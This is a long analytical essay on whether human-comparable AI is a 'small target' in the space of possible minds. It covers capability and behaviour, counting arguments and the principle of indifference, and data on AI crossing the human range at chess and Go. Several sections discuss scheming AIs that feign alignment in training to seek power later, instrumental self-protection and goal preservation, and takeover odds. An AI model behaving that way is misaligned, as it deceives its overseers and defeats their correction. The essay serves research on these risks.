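# Is human-like AI a small target? Capability, behaviour and the target-size argument

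## What the claim says and where it comes from

According to the target-size argument, future artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to be comparable to human beings, because comparable systems make up a very small part of the space of possible systems. Writers picture all the AI systems or minds that could exist as points in this space, and the target is the region that holds the human-comparable ones. Writers on AI have reasoned along these lines since at least the 2000s, some to argue that machines will not want what people want, and others to argue that machines will pass quickly through the human level of ability. "Target-size argument" is a descriptive label for what their arguments have in common, not a term they use.

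### Three forms of the claim

What "comparable to human beings" means varies from writer to writer, and the claim changes with it.

Some treat it as a claim about behaviour, that a mind drawn from the space of possible minds would rarely act, choose or want as a person does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has long held this view. Its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes human minds as a tiny dot among all possible mind designs, and argues that very different minds are unlikely to share the motives peculiar to humans and other mammals. The FAQ makes one exception, for a computer emulation of a human brain, which would start out as a copy of a person. According to the FAQ, any other machine far more capable than people might take the energy and matter they live on, with no built-in concern for them to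 hold it back.

Others make a claim about ability. Here the space is a single scale from no ability to the most that physics allows, and the target is the short stretch of it that people cover. They claim that an AI would rarely be found on that stretch, and often cite the board game Go. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

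Another version of the claim replaces the single scale with an ability profile, meaning a system's levels across many separate abilities, and holds that an AI's profile would rarely match the human one. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) argues that if a machine's skills develop at different rates, others will be far past the human level by the time the slowest reaches it. Its example is arithmetic, at which a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people. A system can miss this target as easily by being too strong in one ability as by being too weak in another. MIRI similarly predicts that weak AIs will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

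A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A machine might have exactly the strengths and weaknesses of a human engineer but none of an engineer's wishes. Another might share human tastes and humour but think a thousand times faster than a person.

### Origins

The idea of a space of minds is older than any argument about the size of the human part. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summarises it in his survey *The Universe of Minds* (2014). Sloman wanted to describe how behaving systems resemble one another and how they differ, rather than sort the world into things with minds and things without. He expected many sharp breaks between these systems instead of one smooth gradation. He proposed surveying what different minds can do and studying how different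 virtual machines (machines that exist as running software) might explain the results. Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties by which Sloman divided the space, including whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can model other minds or put off a goal, and whether it has motives about its own motives. As Yampolskiy describes it, the project does not depend on how much of the space people fill.

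Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made size prominent in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which described a map of mind design space. In one corner, as quoted by Yampolskiy, "a tiny little circle contains all humans". A somewhat larger circle, still tiny, holds all biological life, and the rest of the map is minds in general. The whole map sits inside a vaster space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection because it builds complicated working machinery without being a mind. Yudkowsky meant the diagram as a warning against anthropomorphism. Humans share a brain architecture and so form a natural group that one can generalise about, whereas "AI" covers nearly everything else on the map.

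Yampolskiy extended this picture by equating minds with programs, which makes the number of possible minds infinite. He compared this with the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, all with much the same body and brain design, and wrote that the differences among them are trivial on that scale, as are those among dogs or insects. He expected the study of the space of minds to show the "inhumanity of most possible minds". He left some questions open, including how probability is spread over the space.

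The map was first used to show how minds differ in kind, but writers have also drawn conclusions about ability from it. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) treat the space as the set of possible cognitive algorithms. They infer that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, because human minds can perform only a limited number of these algorithms.

The claim about a single scale also draws on biology. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed MIRI in the early 2010s, made this case in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book. He wrote that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence". He described it as a narrow, accidental marker, set by limits on evolution such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through a primate's birth canal. In his view, the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small next to the gap between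 the idiot and a mouse. A machine has neither of those biological limits. Muehlhauser estimates that its signals could travel about four million times as fast as a brain's, and notes that a computer can be as big as a building. It can also run long chains of sequential steps, while a brain has time for only about a hundred in a rapid computation. He quotes the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who said that computers will be as smart as humans, "but only briefly", before surpassing them.

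This argument doesn't depend on a map of possible minds. Its premises are that the human range of ability is narrow and that nothing about that range would make a machine stop there as its ability rises. MIRI repeated the argument in 2025, including the point that the birth canal limits the size of human brains, and added that an AI can sometimes be given ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

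Yampolskiy quotes the Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel, who in 2013 proposed representing profiles of ability as points in an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability, human or not. Each person, machine or network is a single point, and the more it has of an ability, the further it lies along that axis. J. Storrs Hall had already used the word "allohuman" in 2007 for a mind that is as capable as a human one, but in different areas.

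### Capability, behaviour and the word "human"

Capability is what a system can do at its best, while behaviour is what it actually does, including its manner, choices and mistakes. A chess master who loses to a child on purpose still has a master's capability but is behaving like a beginner.

The human range is the span of ability from weak to best human performance on a task. It is a span because people differ enormously at any kind of mental work. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* calls this variation a core problem with the idea of "human level" intelligence. A system is human-level at a task if its ability lies within the range, and human-like if it behaves as people do, whatever its ability.

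Each property can occur without the other. Some chess programs of the 1980s were human-level at chess, in that they held their own against good club players, but they were not human-like. They chose moves by examining enormous numbers of positions to a fixed depth. They could calculate everything within that depth without error and still blunder because the refutation lay one move beyond it. The reverse case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions, and some users confided in it as they would in a person. Its manner was human-like, but it could understand or solve almost nothing.

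Published usage is looser than these definitions. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, uses "human-level AI" to mean AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, though usually without being indistinguishable from a human. The project warns that if this means being at least as good as a person at every skill, the first such machine will in practice be much better at many of them and will look "very super-human". "Human-level" then means "at least human", which is a different target from the human range. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the forecasting website The Uncertain Future, asks only for broadly human-equivalent capabilities, possibly in a different balance, and says the machine need not have a sense of humour, consciousness or the ability to love. *Relative ability*, a reference page, suggests avoiding the term because it derails so many conversations.

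### Training methods and Elo ratings

Two training methods affect where in the space an AI system ends up. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, a program that generates text. The model learns to predict text that mostly comes from people, so it learns from a record of human behaviour. Reinforcement learning is training by rewarding successful outputs, which need not resemble anything a person ever did. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without seeing any human games. MIRI reports that it started with no knowledge of the game and was far stronger than the best people three days later. Developers of language models commonly use pretraining first and then reinforcement learning.

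To say where a system stands relative to the human range, one needs a scale that people and machines share. Games have one in the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected result of a game between them:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here *d* is the first player's rating minus the second's. *E* is the first player's expected score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, 200 about 0.76, 400 about 0.91 and 800 about 0.99.

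Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's, *E*/(1 − *E*), equals 10^(*d*/400), so every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. If Ann is 200 points above Ben and Ben is 200 above Carl, the ratio is about 3.16 for Ann against Ben and for Ben against Carl, and the product of the two, 10, for Ann against Carl. Because the formula uses only rating differences, adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, and a rating of zero has no special meaning. Ratings also depend only on results, so two players with the same rating may play in completely different styles. Elo therefore measures how well a system plays, but not whether it plays like a person.

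### Why forecasters care

If the claims about ability are right, AI will be roughly comparable to people for only a short time, or hardly at all. *The Problem* says that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the comments, a reader objected that this seemed false so far for chess, mathematics, essay writing and code, and even for Go unless one chose the starting point carefully. A defender of the essay conceded the exaggeration and offered a milder version, in which people usually lose the ability to compete within "a handful of years" of AI becoming competitive with professionals.

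The milder version changes the forecast because, if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years, the far stronger AIs that follow will arrive in a world where the weaker ones are already at work. One participant judged that three years of this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Another replied that nobody can model that period with much confidence, and that people who plan around it are too sure of what it will be like.

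The timing matters to economists too, though cost complicates it. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that matches people at any price from AI that does so at the price of a human worker, and only the cheaper kind directly affects the labour market. Grace points out that the expensive kind could come years earlier, though people often imagine the two arriving together.

The claim about behaviour bears instead on whether human psychology is any guide to AI. People predict one another largely by asking what they would do in the other's place, which works because their minds are alike. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, asks whether the first AI of generally human-level ability will work internally very much as humans do, very differently, or in some ambiguous mixture of the two. A machine could count as very much like a human inside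 without getting angry, growing old or being slow at arithmetic, and having those surface traits would not be enough to make it so.

MIRI's FAQ predicts that a superintelligent machine will try to protect itself, gather resources and keep its original goals, because these steps help with almost any goal a machine could have. The prediction does not depend on any likeness to people, so a forecaster who thinks the resemblance is slight can use it in place of psychology.

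## Whether a small region means a small probability

Written out in full, the target-size argument runs as follows:

1. There is a space of possible systems.
2. The human region is a small fraction of that space.
3. AI development picks from the space roughly evenly.
4. So AI will probably miss the human region.

If every possible AI is equally likely to be picked, a small human region does mean a small probability, just as someone with one of the million tickets in a fair lottery will almost certainly lose. But people who make the argument tend to dwell on the size of the human region and leave the assumption of even picking unstated. Without that assumption, the region's size doesn't determine its probability.

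### What the space contains

Yampolskiy's space of minds is infinite, and a fraction of an infinite set depends on how one counts. If the whole numbers are listed in the usual order, half of them are even. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only a third are even, although the list still includes every whole number.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith ran into this difficulty with goals in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether advanced AI systems will behave well in training only to gain power later. He notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so one needs a measure (a rule that gives every part of the space a size) and not just a count. A neural network on a real computer is easier to handle because its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer can store only finitely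 many settings of them.

It also matters what the space includes. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that most things created at random would not be minds at all. A large neural network with random parameters outputs noise or nothing. So human-like and alien minds are both rare among all programs. To make a forecast, we would want to know what share of the systems people might actually build are human-like, but nobody has a list of those systems.

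### A billion binary choices

The claim that the human region is small often rests on a count of possible designs. A well-known version appears in *Mind design space is wide*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. In this version, designing a mind involves at least a billion choices with two options each. Each choice doubles the number of possible designs, so a billion choices give 2^1,000,000,000, a number with about 301 million digits.

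Arbital applies this to sweeping claims about minds. The claim that every possible mind has property P has 2^1,000,000,000 chances to be false, since a single exception refutes it, while the claim that at least one possible mind has P has equally many chances to be true. It is therefore very risky to claim that all AIs would be kind, or that all of them would want power. The article also finds some hope in this, because even if most minds have a property that people dislike, designers may be able to find an unusual mind without it.

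That much is sound, except that the chances are not independent of one another, and some universal claims are true however large the space is. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program will ever stop. Adding more programs to the space does not make an exception more likely.

The number of possible minds doesn't determine how large the human region is or how likely any one mind is. Suppose a mind is human-like if 100 of the billion choices go a particular way, and the rest make no difference. Then 2^999,999,900 designs are human-like, which is an enormous number but only one part in 2^100 of the space, or roughly one in 10^30. If designers tossed a fair coin for every choice, that fraction would also be the probability of a human-like mind. But if each of the 100 choices independently went the human way 99 times out of 100,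 the probability would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, even though the region would be the same size.

The total number of choices doesn't affect either figure. Both would be the same with ten billion choices instead of one billion, provided the same 100 mattered. Gyges quotes two other versions of the passage, one with a million bits and a 2008 version by Yudkowsky with a trillion, and the conclusion is the same in each.

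Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky and MIRI nonetheless reason from size to probability, and cites a claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones however people train it. Gyges thinks this phrase makes sense only for something like a random draw. The essay compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible proteins work. But evolution doesn't assemble proteins from scratch. The proteins with which people see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human-produced data. Gyges accepts that an AI could still turn out very strange or hostile, and objects only to treating this as nearly certain because the space is large.

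### The principle of indifference

The usual justification for supposing that development picks evenly is the principle of indifference, according to which a person with no reason to expect one outcome more than another should give them equal probabilities. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the principle works for coins and dice because people make them to behave that way. It can give the wrong answer even for a die if one describes the outcomes more finely. A die can point in any direction as it falls, and spreading probability evenly over those directions would imply that it often comes to rest on a corner. One can also describe outcomes so coarsely ("either it happens or it doesn't") that every event gets a probability of 50%.

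The classic demonstration of the problem is Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, applies to the goals of future AI. The paradox involves a circle, an equilateral triangle inside it whose corners touch the circle, and a chord (a straight line across the circle) picked at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Pick two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, and that arc is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
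- Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point falls in the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre. A circle of that size has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

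All three methods spread the probability evenly, but over different things, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is picked. The post compares this to map projections such as Mercator, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Sorting future AIs by their goals also means choosing a projection, and the resulting proportions may come from that choice.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, would repair the principle by applying it only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If X explains Y, one may spread probability evenly over X but must work out the probabilities of Y from those of X. This would rule out an even spread over an AI's abilities or behaviour, since its parameters explain both, and training explains the parameters. Belrose and Pope do not accept the repair, and they add that it would not justify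 an even spread over goals either, because they regard an AI's goals as a summary of its behaviour, not a cause of it.

Doing without the principle of indifference altogether is harder. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. With no other evidence, it seems right to give any particular resident a probability of about one in a thousand of being the murderer, even though the murderer wasn't chosen at random. He asks what Belrose and Pope would use instead in such cases. However, a space of minds has no units as obvious as the residents of a town.

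### One human range on three scales

The claim about ability is open to the same objection, because ability has no natural unit. Suppose that scores on some test run from 1 to 10,000 and that the human range is 10 to 100. Spread the probability evenly over the scores, and the human range gets

$$\frac{100 - 10}{10{,}000 - 1} \approx 0.9\%$$

If we instead spread the probability evenly over the logarithms of the scores, each factor of ten gets an equal share. The logarithms run from 0 to 4 and the human range covers 1 to 2, so it gets 25% of the probability.

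Suppose also that the score is the number of tasks a system finishes in a day. One could equally well measure the number of days it needs per task. That number runs from 1 down to 0.0001, and the human range runs from 0.1 down to 0.01.

| Even spread over | Below the human range | Within it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| Logarithm of tasks per day | 25% | 25% | 50% |
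| Days per task | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |

Two forecasters who know the same things about the machines will disagree if one counts tasks per day and the other counts days per task. The first will be almost sure that AI is superhuman, and the second will be fairly sure that it is subhuman.

Elo ratings are logarithmic in this sense. If the test scores were ratios of expected scores, the whole scale would span 1,600 Elo points and the human range would span 400. Muehlhauser's comparison of the mouse, the village idiot and Einstein also depends on the scale, because stretching or squeezing a scale of ability can make either gap the larger one without changing their order. Choosing one scale over another for a forecast requires facts about how AI improves. For example, if each year's systems score a fixed multiple of the previous year's, AI spends equal time on each factor of ten, and the logarithmic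 spread is the right one for a year picked at random.

### Generated faces

One can count the possible digital images of a given size exactly. A 1024 by 1024 image has 1,048,576 pixels, each with 8-bit red, green and blue channels. That makes 25,165,824 bits, so there are 2^25,165,824 possible images, a number with about 7.6 million digits.

Almost none of these images are faces. In a photograph of a face, neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours. In an image drawn at random, with every possible image equally likely, a pixel's red value comes within 16 steps of its neighbour's only about one time in eight, and this would have to happen hundreds of thousands of times to produce a face. A person who drew images this way for the lifetime of the universe would see only coloured static.

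Faces make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet a trained face generator produces one nearly every time. The generator is a program that turns a list of random numbers into an image. Chance picks only the numbers, and training on photographs has adjusted the program until almost every list leads to a face. Training has therefore given nearly all the probability to a small region of the space of images.

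Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out a single component, such as boredom, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) answered that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but that programs trained on photographs do not leave out noses. She found almost no blatantly odd faces on a website that shows generated ones. She compared a person who omits boredom when trying to write down human values to a child who omits the nose when drawing a face from memory. A system that learned values as well as the generator learned faces might quite easily end up with good ones.

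She made an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want. Its real values could be almost anything.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, agreed that AI can work out what a face is, but replied that if someone asks it for the most face-like thing possible, the result will not look much like a human face. Other researchers then argued over what this request means. One set a face generator's random inputs to zero, the likeliest point in its input space, and got a normal face. Another reading is to search for the image that gets the highest score from a program that rates how face-like images are. Several participants expected that image to be grotesque, because a hard enough search finds the errors in the scoring. Grace's defenders objected that face generators do not work this way. Soares's defenders answered that people will want AI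 to find the best plan or essay, not just a typical one.

The objection counts against Grace's conclusion about values, but it doesn't support the assumption that every point in the space is equally likely to be picked. Nobody in the exchange disputed that the generator hits a tiny target nearly every time. Soares had in mind a different way of picking from the same space, which makes a normal face less likely even though the number of faces stays the same. It therefore matters whether training a language model is more like sampling or more like searching for the highest score, and the answer differs between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

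### The dispute over counting arguments

Researchers have debated even picking in most detail for scheming, Carlsmith's word for performing well in training in order to gain power later. The inference about scheming has the same form as the target-size argument, although scheming is not the opposite of human-likeness, since people do it too. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

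One objection to any such argument is that factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith therefore counts only the models that earn high reward. Suppose the reward is for collecting gold coins during a training episode. To earn high reward, a non-schemer has to want gold coins, something very closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now and gain power later. So there seem to be more schemers than non-schemers among high-reward models, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

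Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. It assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the high-reward models, and he sees no good reason to think so. In his analogy, Bob lives in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio of restaurants is a poor guide to where he had dinner.

Carlsmith also works out how little selection might overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and that each step of gradient descent (the usual training method, which improves a network in many small steps) can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps cancel the ratio, and he understands that a very large training run may have more than a million. He made up the ratio, so the example only illustrates proportions.

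He finds a weaker version, the "hazy" counting argument, more persuasive. The argument is that training could seemingly produce a schemer that earns high reward in many ways, so without a strong reason to think it would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled.

Belrose and Pope reject both versions. Their main argument is a parody about overfitting, which is when a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, but it can do almost anything outside the training set if it overfits. By the parody's reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits, because there are more ways to overfit.

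They quantify this with an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 of these functions get all of them right. The share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute. The network still generalised to problems it had not seen.

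Training usually finds networks that work on new data, even though bad networks are within reach. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who searched for networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. They found many close to the network that ordinary training reaches. These scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%, while the ordinary network scored 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible networks does not predict what training produces, and that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

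Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that they should have counted programs, not the functions those programs compute. In his example, a set of data points lies on a straight line. Only one function follows the line everywhere, while countless functions fit the points and do something else in between. But a program that computes the line needs only a short rule, and the rest of its code can be anything. If the rule takes 50 bits, about one program in 2^50 computes the line. If the memorised points take up 500 bits, only about one program in 2^500 contains them, and this figure already covers every variation in what the program does between the points. Counted this way, programs that compute the line far outnumber those that memorise the points, and the parody no longer yields its false conclusion.

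Another participant in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applied this to goals, arguing that a long list of possible goals is equivalent to one short specification with a blank that anything can fill. On this view, the argument from number and the argument from simplicity are the same argument, which could still favour schemers. Belrose answered that she saw no reason to expect neural networks to behave like random programs. Hubinger accepted that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the count there.

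Carlsmith defended the hazy version by returning to Bob. Suppose the town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and it turns out that Bob went golfing last week. Someone who had bet on the cinema was wrong, but this gives them little reason to change their guess about the restaurant. Likewise, we know from the fact that networks generalise that training favours some property that overfitted networks lack. To apply this to scheming, Belrose and Pope would have to say what the property is and show that schemers lack it too. The property could be simplicity, but schemers may well have simple goals.

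I find no winner to declare on scheming itself.

The parody does show that an outcome isn't probable merely because most of the possibilities lead to it, and the target-size argument depends on that inference. Carlsmith had already declined to make it, and Hubinger could defend the counting argument only by specifying what to count, which amounts to choosing how to weight the possibilities.

### Attempts to measure the weighting

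Since 2025 several researchers have studied the weighting of neural networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance of getting a network that behaves almost identically to Pythia 31M, a small language model, by drawing its parameters at random from the distribution used to set them before training. They put it at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, roughly the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The figure covers only this model's behaviour, and many other networks would have predicted text equally well. But training did produce this model, so the chance of drawing a network at random before training is a poor guide to whether training will produce it.

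Scherlis and Belrose also found that networks which overfit occupy smaller regions of parameter space than networks which generalise. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis: a network's design gives simple functions more volume in parameter space, and the chance that training reaches a particular function that fits the data is roughly proportional to its volume. If so, training samples roughly evenly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. The resulting spread over behaviours is still extremely uneven, because so many settings compute the same simple functions. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which the chance is exactly proportional to volume.

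Earlier tests of the idea had disagreed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the unfavourable test had used at most 32 training examples and the favourable one many more. They studied small image classifiers whose parameters are all either +1 or −1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how well a randomly drawn network classifies new images, given that it classifies all the training images correctly. The advantage of networks trained by gradient descent over these random networks generally shrank as the training set grew. So with more data, the search method matters less, and what the network's design makes common matters more. These networks had at most about 152,000 parameters, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

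Pakman and colleagues warn against treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the new data it is tested on, so saying that networks generalise because good generalisers occupy a large volume is close to circular. They prefer to start from simplicity, for which there is some theory. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. It leaves open whether the bias extends to everything that a short program can do. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), current explanations of why networks generalise all rely on a preference for simpler models among those that fit the data, but none includes a proof that this kind of simplicity leads to good generalisation.

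A preference for simplicity need not favour human-likeness, because several goals or habits may fit the same training data and the simplest may not be the most human. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that a number of goals are consistent with the rewards given in training, and that the biases of the learning process determine which one the system ends up with. Of the steps that could lead to a power-seeking AI, the paper describes the formation of undesirable long-term goals in training as the least certain.

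### What survives

In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a critic argued that even if nobody knows the right weighting, nearly every weighting gives friendly AI very little weight unless someone builds very specific information into it. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave a biological example. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet intelligent animals commonly have legs because natural selection favoured them. The critic's position was closer to the author's than it first seemed. He would start from minute odds for a random network, but thought that almost all the work was in finding out how training changes those odds.

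One can write this division of labour as a formula. Let *f* be the target's share of the space. Let *r* be the number of times more probability an average point in the target gets than an average point in the whole space. Then the probability of hitting the target is

$$P = f \times r$$

If every point in the space is equally likely to be picked, *r* is 1. The target's probability equals its size only in that case. For a 50% chance of a hit, *r* has to be 1/(2*f*). In the example with test scores, where the human range is 0.9% of the scale, development would have to make that range about 55 times as likely as even picking would. If the target is one part in 2^100 of the space, *r* must be 2^99. The size of the target still matters, because it determines how strongly something must favour the target before a hit becomes likely.

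Large values of *r* can be easy to obtain. One participant in the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay cited a 2023 experiment in which a program was trained on a video game with a coin always at the right-hand edge. It learned to run right and ignored the coin. When the researchers moved the coin around in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the program learned to go for the coin. A vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

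If nothing in an AI's development bears on a trait, there is no reason for *r* to be large, and a small target is a fair reason to expect a miss. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself is rewarded for winning. The training does not favour moves that a person would choose over equally good moves that no person would, so where the two differ, a human style of play would be something of a coincidence. The program's strength is different, because training directly increases it and does not stop at the human level. An argument that AI will miss the human range in capability or behaviour has to start from what the training rewards, and so does an argument that AI will fall within that range.

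## How wide the human range of ability is

Anyone who expects AI to pass quickly through the human level must assume that the human range of ability is narrow. The usual test is to place all minds on a single scale of ability and ask how much of it people occupy. A single scale is a simplification, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against it, but both sides of the dispute over how wide the human range is have mostly accepted it.

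### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known picture of a narrow human range comes from Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), which describes two scales of intelligence he drew in his lectures. The first ran from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life, because people deal only with other people. The second had a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two side by side, and continued far to the right.

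Yudkowsky's evidence was that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He allowed that Einstein may have had minor genetic differences, which he compared to engine tweaks, but said the difference in design between a chimpanzee and a human is far larger. He wrote that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

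The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read science fiction about planet-sized computers since he was twelve, and he imagined those at the right-hand end, though he granted that fiction is not evidence.

The diagram shows the gap between the idiot and Einstein as small compared with both the gap between a mouse and the idiot and the room above Einstein. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, disputes only the first comparison. It argues that the human range is large relative to the space below it, and leaves open how far ability extends above it. The diagram's main claim, that the human range is small compared with the room above it, could therefore be true even if AI Impacts is right.

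### Performance, effort and years

Yudkowsky measured the gap between two brains by how much the design of one would have to change to produce the other. Forecasters use at least three other measures. The first is performance, or how well a system does a task. The second is development effort, or how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. The third is the number of years AI took to get from weak human performance to the best human performance. This is the easiest to look up and is often used as a proxy for development effort.

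People can differ greatly in performance. AI Impacts puts human chess ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2800 for a world champion. Under the Elo formula, that 2,000-point gap gives the champion an expected score 100,000 times the beginner's. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. People look much more alike on other measures. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on many physical and mental abilities and found that the best often exceeded the worst by a factor of only two or three.

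The effort needed to improve performance by a given amount depends on how a system is built. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reported that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. At that rate, covering 2,000 points through hardware alone takes between 33 and 67 doublings, or at least ten billion times as much hardware. Grace also made a very rough estimate for brains. Doubling a brain's size is a change of about seven standard deviations, and since brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, this might add two standard deviations of intelligence. She converted that into about 300 Elo points, using a figure that a book on chess talent gives without justification. Seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase in size, would then be enough to cover 2,000 points. The increase in hardware needed is therefore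 at least a hundred million times larger than the increase in brain size.

The number of years AI takes to cross the human range is also an imperfect measure of the effort required. A company that spends a thousand times as much on hardware as anyone before it gets ten doublings at once, which for a chess program means 300 to 600 rating points. The same ten doublings might take twenty years if the company waited for hardware to become cheaper. A slow crossing may therefore mean that the task is hard, or just that few people were working on it.

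### How long AI took

AI Impacts' original survey found that chess programs took about forty years to improve from roughly 1300 to 2800 Elo. Go programs covered most of the human range in about twenty-five years, and checkers programs took about forty to go from respectable amateur to world class. The chess figure came from a graph that was apparently drawn before 1993, so the last part of the graph was a projection, though AI Impacts judged it approximately correct. The project's later case studies, which measure from beginner level, give somewhat longer times for chess and Go and about the same time for checkers.

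| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: about 800 Elo | 2006: above the best human rating | about 49 |
| Go | by 1987: better than beginners | 2017: better than the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| Checkers | about 1956: beats novices | 1994: close to the world champion | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: beats new players | 2018: high professional level | about 21 |

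*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2006 because the program Rybka then reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 from 2014. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not settle which player has the higher rating. The early figures are uncertain because AI Impacts found no transparent source for them. The Swedish list also rates programs mostly on games against one another, so its ratings correspond only roughly to human ones.

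With those reservations, the chess figures count against the view that the human range is narrow. The best program of July 2020 had a rating of 3558, so the human range covers about three quarters of the distance between a beginner and the strongest player, human or machine, at that time. Programs also improved at about the same rate before and after they reached the top of the human range, gaining about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020.

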